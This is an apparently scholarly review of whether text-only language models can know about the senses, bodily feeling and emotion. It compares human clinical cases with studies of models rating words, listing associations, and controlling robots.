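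The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Hohmann directed the men's attention to their feelings and away from the accompanying thoughts, while Bermond and colleagues counted thoughts and urges as part of the emotion. A person may, for example, want comfort without feeling her stomach tighten. However, Bermond and colleagues also asked patients directly about the intensity of their feelings of fear. Twelve patients said these feelings had become stronger, five said weaker and 19 reported no change.

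A serious injury also gives people new things to fear and grieve over, which could hide a loss of feeling. In Hohmann's study, the three men whose fear had increased all talked about falling. Both studies relied on people's memories of how they had felt years before.

*Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes a more recent study that didn't depend on such memories. Pistoia and colleagues compared healthy people with people who had complete spinal injuries. The injured participants recognized emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional responses to frightening and angry scenes. As in pure autonomic failure, the ability to recognize other people's emotions seems less impaired than the ability to sense one's own.

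### Why these losses are only partial

A spinal injury leaves many bodily signals intact. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so even someone with a broken neck receives some signals from her heart and stomach. Her face can still flush and her mouth go dry. Pure autonomic failure mainly prevents the body's automatic responses, and patients can still feel a touch or a burn.

The losses also usually come late. Hohmann chose men who could remember adult emotional life before their injury, because he needed them to compare their feelings before and after it. They are therefore poor stand-ins for a system that has never felt anything, since a man who says he is "mentally" angry knows what ordinary anger felt like.

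People with Möbius syndrome are typically born unable to move much of their faces, so they don't learn what it feels like to smile or frown. But according to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, they experience emotions and recognize other people's expressions normally. This suggests that people can develop emotions without feedback from their own facial movements, though people with Möbius syndrome can still feel a racing heart or a tight stomach.

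Brain imaging suggests that the brain can represent an emotion in a similar way whether it comes from a face or from words. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, scanned people as they followed changes in valence and arousal, shown either by faces that gradually changed expression or by a series of phrases. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, responded to both with the same kind of grid-like pattern. But the participants presumably had ordinary feelings, so the result doesn't show that a brain could have formed emotion concepts from words alone.

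### The missing human case

Chalmers doubts that a person born without any working senses would ever come to think, but he knows of no actual case. Even if he is right, that wouldn't show that a language model can't think, because a human brain may need sensory signals to develop for biological reasons that don't apply to a computer program.

A person with no senses also couldn't learn language, because people learn it through a sense, as Bridgman and Keller did by touch. So no human can have language without any other contact with the world, as a text-only model does, and human data can't check whether conclusions about blindness extend to a system with no senses. Chalmers speculates that future technology might allow a person to think without ever having sensed anything, but adds that creating such a person would probably be cruel.

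## How models compare with people on each sense and on bodily feeling

Text-only models can supply some of the evidence that human cases can't. Researchers can ask a model about one sense at a time and see where its answers differ from people's.

If having no senses or bodily feeling were like being blind many times over, a model should know roughly as much about each sense as a blind person knows about color. Its gaps should be modest and local, such as being wrong about how particular things taste or feel, as blind people often are about the colors of particular objects. But if blind people do well because they can relate what they hear to their other experiences, a model's gaps should be broad, and largest for words that depend most on the body, as emotion words seem to.

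These predictions concern knowledge, so good scores would count against the claim that a system without senses can know little about what the senses reveal. They would not refute Harnad, who thinks a model can give many right answers without grounding any of its words.

### Rating thousands of words

Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words on seven qualities not tied to a particular sense, including valence, arousal and size. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word names through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human raters.

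When the researchers asked how much the model experienced something by smelling or touching it, the model kept generating replies that it had no body. They therefore changed the question to ask how much "human beings" experience it. The scores measure how well a model reproduces what people report, and a model could score well without experiencing anything.

For each quality, Xu and colleagues compared how closely a model's ratings followed a person's with how closely one person's ratings followed another's. They counted a match when they found no reliable sign that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. The models matched human agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 produced all six matches on the senses and movement.

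The counts don't show how far the other models fell short. For that, the researchers used Cohen's d, which expresses the distance between two averages in units of how much the individual values vary:

d = (average person–person correlation − average model–person correlation) / standard deviation

If two people's ratings correlate at .50 on average, a model's correlate with a person's at .30, and the standard deviation is .10, then d is 2. A d of 0 means that the model's ratings match people's as closely as people's ratings match each other, and a negative d means that the model's match more closely. If both sets of correlations had the same bell-shaped spread, a d of 1.84 would mean that the average correlation between two people was higher than about 97 percent of the correlations between the model and a person.

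| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Arousal | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| Interoception | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Movement (lowest to highest of five) | 0.29 to 1.82 | −0.40 to 0.36 | 0.89 to 2.28 | 1.14 to 2.53 |

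A model could agree with people about valence more closely than they agree with each other because each person's ratings combine a view that most people share and quirks of their own. If two people's ratings correlate at .49, somebody whose ratings exactly matched the shared view would correlate with each of them at √.49, or .70. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may come close to the shared view. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a similar proposal, that language models reproduce the collective structure of people's inner representations but not those of any individual.

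The prediction of broad gaps fits GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini, which fell short on every sense and every kind of movement. It fits GPT-4 poorly, because that model had a large gap only for hearing.

The results support the prediction about depth less well. Interoception had only the third or fourth largest gap of the six senses in each model, and taste had the largest gap in three of the models. Models did among their best on valence and arousal, the two qualities most closely tied to emotion. A model can learn that "grief" is unpleasant from almost anything written about grief, even if people may need their bodies to feel that it is.

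Training on images does not explain the differences in the models' interoception scores. GPT-4 and Gemini were both trained on images, but their scores were 0.11 and 4.06. GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, came closer to people than Gemini did. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

The researchers collected the OpenAI models' ratings in mid-2023 and used the first version of Gemini. The large gaps may therefore reflect the limited ability of these older models as much as the senses and bodily feeling they lacked.

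### Larger models rate the senses better

Chlapanis and colleagues ran a similar test on 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 English nouns on 14 qualities, such as color, sound, emotion, morality and time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of .76 with people's. The researchers estimated the highest correlation one could expect as about .89 in their main results but about .78 in their detailed calculations. If the second figure is right, the best models have almost no room to improve.

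The larger of two Llama 3.1 models, both trained only on text, scored much higher than the smaller one on sensory qualities but about the same on the group of qualities that includes emotion, thought and morality. On the sensory qualities, the version with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored −.16, which means its ratings tended slightly in the wrong direction, while the version with 70 billion scored .73. On the other group, the two scored .74 and .75. Neither model had any senses, so a low sensory score doesn't necessarily result from lacking them.

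Movement was an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached .58 on how much a word relates to one's own motion, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only .12, and larger models were not consistently better. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, or that people may rarely describe their movements in writing. Someone explaining how to open a jar, for example, seldom mentions what the shoulders do. Both explanations fit the results, but more detailed writing about movement should help only if the second is right.

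Chlapanis and colleagues did not ask about interoception separately. The closest evidence on newer models is in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), where Lee, Park and colleagues had OpenAI models rate 3,611 words for the six senses and compared the results with how well two groups of ten people agreed.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
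|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interoception | .549 | .660 | .725 | .707 |
| Sight | .360 | .690 | .439 | .696 |
| Hearing | .535 | .713 | .694 | .781 |
| Touch | −.098 | .697 | .604 | .757 |
| Taste | .387 | .474 | .479 | .474 |
| Smell | .257 | .574 | .575 | .562 |

GPT-4o did about as well as people on interoception, taste and smell, though it had no access to any of them. Its weakest result relative to people was for sight, one of the senses it did have. The comparison slightly favored the models, because the researchers compared the models' ratings with the average of at least 20 people, which is steadier than an average of ten. Even so, the pattern is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if each missing sense left its own gap.

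### Listing what comes to mind

Models' answers resemble people's much less when the prompt doesn't specify which quality to consider. In another test, Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same 21 models to name four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (sensation and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and verbal associations) and compared the results with those of an earlier study of people.

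For each word, the researchers calculated what share of the answers fell into each category. For example, 60 percent of people's answers for "grief" might concern emotions and internal states, but only 5 percent for "theory". A model's correlation with people is high if its shares rise and fall across the words in the same way. A model that names fewer emotions overall can still have a high correlation if it names most of them for the same words as people do.

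No model's average correlation exceeded about .37, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about .97. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and internal states. Even models from different companies gave answers more like one another's than like people's. Larger models did not do reliably better, and the text-only Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored highest.

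The method doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers used another language model to sort the answers, but when people sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by only .014. Language could also have mattered, because the people in the earlier study answered in German and the models in English. But in a second experiment, with different words and categories, the models again stayed below .4, compared with .91 for people.

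The results of Chlapanis and colleagues cast doubt on their view that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract words. Models did better on concrete words than on abstract ones, but they still reached only .29 to .53 on concrete words in the second experiment, while people again exceeded .9.

The free lists are the best evidence for the prediction that models differ most from people where the body matters. A person thinking of "failure" may remember a sinking stomach or a particular bad afternoon. A text-only model has never had either, so one might expect it to name words that often appear near "failure" instead.

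But the lists also reflect habits of speech. Developers train models to give useful, general answers, so a model that sounds like a reference book will probably mention fewer feelings than a student filling in a questionnaire. A person can write a dry dictionary entry for "grief" while grieving. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare models before and after assistant training. They could also give the task to people born blind. If blind people named emotions and internal states as often as sighted people do, the models' lists would differ from people's in a way that blindness does not cause.

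The researchers did find that two small Gemma models represent the relevant information internally. Some of the models' features became more active for words that people had rated as more emotional or more sensory. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to internal states in one model, that model named more internal states. It could therefore use information about feelings that it did not use without this change.

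### What a good rating requires

Ratings have the opposite weakness, because a system can get them right in ways that have little to do with sensing. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) predicted people's ratings for the senses and movement from word vectors alone. One of their methods finds the five words with the most similar vectors and averages their ratings, giving closer words more weight. To predict how much people feel "dread" in their bodies, for example, it might average the ratings of words such as "fear" and "worry". With vectors learned from text, this method nearly halved the average squared error compared with giving every word the average rating.

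The method still needs people's ratings of the neighboring words, because the vectors contain information about which words people experience alike but aren't enough to tell which group is bodily and which is visual. A language model can learn this from ordinary sentences, since people write that dread is a feeling in the stomach and that glitter is something they see.

Gupta and colleagues then used a program to predict which made-up words people would connect with each sense, and asked 281 students to choose. For interoception, the predictions correlated with the students' choices at .73, the highest figure for any sense. Words containing "tion" were among those the students chose most often. The words don't name anything, so the students couldn't have felt what they name. Since "-tion" is a common ending for abstract nouns, both the students and the program may have relied on spelling.

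The choice of measure can also reverse the results. Taste had the largest gap for three of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, but taste and smell had the smallest errors in Gupta and colleagues' predictions. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so people rate them near zero. A program can keep its error small by predicting near zero for nearly every word, but to get a high correlation it also has to put the words in the right order.

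In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) improved a model's ratings without giving it another sense. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 words. Its correlation with people's ratings rose from .32 to .83 for touch, and ended above .8 for seven of the 11 senses and kinds of movement. Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's English ratings, so it had learned more than a list of words and their ratings.

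The improvement did not carry over well between kinds of task. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead, its ratings for interoception, hearing and smell were no better than before. If the first kind of training had given the model something like a body's knowledge, one would expect it to depend less on the format of the question. A simpler explanation is that the model learned how people use a rating scale.

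Models and people differ on individual words in ways that an overall correlation doesn't show. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated "poem", "burden" and "majesty" much higher for interoception than people did, and "leukemia", "psychosis" and "rabies" lower. The researchers think the models connected interoception with anything that stirs emotion, while people thought of pain or fear when they read the names of diseases. GPT-4o's average interoception rating was also higher than people's, at 1.92 out of 5 compared with 1.07, a difference that a rank correlation doesn't measure.

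*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* raises the possibility that people use words for inner sensations less consistently than words for sights and sounds. This would be a problem for the human standard, and it would mean that text contains less information about those sensations. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this, since people agreed about interoception (.707) as well as they did about sight (.696). But they were rating how much a word involves the inside of the body, and two people can both rate "dread" highly yet feel it quite differently. Ratings and novels may both be too imprecise to show that difference.

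### Whether images help

If the gaps come from missing sensory input, supplying some of it should narrow them. Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One question is which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Another is whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. All the questions are in words, so text-only models can attempt them.

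Four pairs of models allowed a close comparison because developers had built one model in each pair by adding vision to the other. The models with vision scored 2.32 percentage points higher on average, with gains of about 1.6 to 3.4 points. Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the best score of any model on the questions about sight, with 61 percent right, compared with 85 percent for people.

The models did far better on the other senses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 92 percent of the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, slightly more than people's 88 percent. With sight, the models had trouble mostly with space. The hardest questions asked them to imagine rotating a symbol, folding a rectangle or moving a limb, while questions about color were easier. A person can answer the question about elbows by standing up and trying it, but the models had to work it out from descriptions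 that few people write.

These results count against the simplest form of both predictions. The models answered questions about taste and smell well despite having neither sense, so lacking a sense did not always produce a gap. But their errors about space appeared in questions about shapes, symbols and bodies, so they were not confined to one small topic either. Yang and colleagues did not ask about interoception, and the models they tested are now about two years old.

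Xu and colleagues found more sign of a benefit from images. Of their 18 qualities, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on those for which people's ratings were most closely related to their ratings for sight. The closeness of that relationship accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved, compared with 26 percent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images. The analysis also treated a quality as closely related to sight whether it rose or fell with sight. Interoception therefore counted, because words for things people feel inside their bodies tend to be less visual. A model that learns from pictures which words name visible things could get better at guessing which words name feelings, as somebody might guess that "remorse" is felt because it can't be photographed. Its interoception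 ratings would then improve without any information from inside a body.

Direct comparisons between models give little support for a general benefit from training on more than text. GPT-4o was trained on sound and video as well as text and images, but Lee and colleagues found that it did no better than GPT-4 on hearing and much worse on sight. In Chlapanis and colleagues' ratings, the text-only Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored .81 on the sensory qualities, and the version with vision scored .30. Developers change many things between versions, so these results don't show that images do harm, only that any benefit from adding images or sound can be too small to outweigh other changes in training.

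*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports much larger gains. The researchers gave written questions about science and everyday life to two Llama models and to versions of them with vision. Vision raised the share of correct answers from 68.0 to 77.5 percent for the smaller pair and from 78.8 to 85.5 percent for the larger. The advantage was greatest for questions with the most concrete words, as one would expect if the models had learned about visible things from pictures. However, the versions with vision also had more parameters and more training, and they did better even on the most abstract questions, so part of the gain probably did not come from seeing.

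Training on images can change how a model handles text even when its scores barely change. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), researchers removed a pattern of internal activity that came from training on images. The models then did worse on written problems about space, but not on logic problems. This is good evidence that models use something they learned from pictures when they reason about space in words. The experiment concerned only vision, so it isn't evidence about feelings such as hunger or dread.

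### Models that control robots

Language models can now also move things. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the painting was surprisingly good. Williams links this to the model's improved spatial reasoning, the area where the older models had done worst.

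The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested such control more systematically in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which had models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with the room, lighting and some details changed.

This partly meets what Harnad asks for, since the model has to find objects and do the right thing with them, and it can learn from its mistakes. But the model kept only the notes and code it had written during practice, so it carried what it had learned by moving into the new scenes as text, whereas a person who practices lifting a box also changes how her body moves. The test measured whether the robot completed its tasks, so we can't tell from it whether controlling a body improved the model's grasp of words such as "lift" and "stumble".

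A model that controls a real or simulated robot can see, move and fail at a task, but it has no living body whose temperature, oxygen and blood sugar it must keep within safe limits. To test whether this matters for knowledge, researchers could train a model on robot control and compare its answers about movement and bodily feeling before and after. If it improved on "lift" and "stumble" but not on "nausea" and "dread", that would suggest that acting on the world and regulating a body contribute different kinds of knowledge. If it was already as accurate as people on all four words, the test could not show what a body adds to knowledge.
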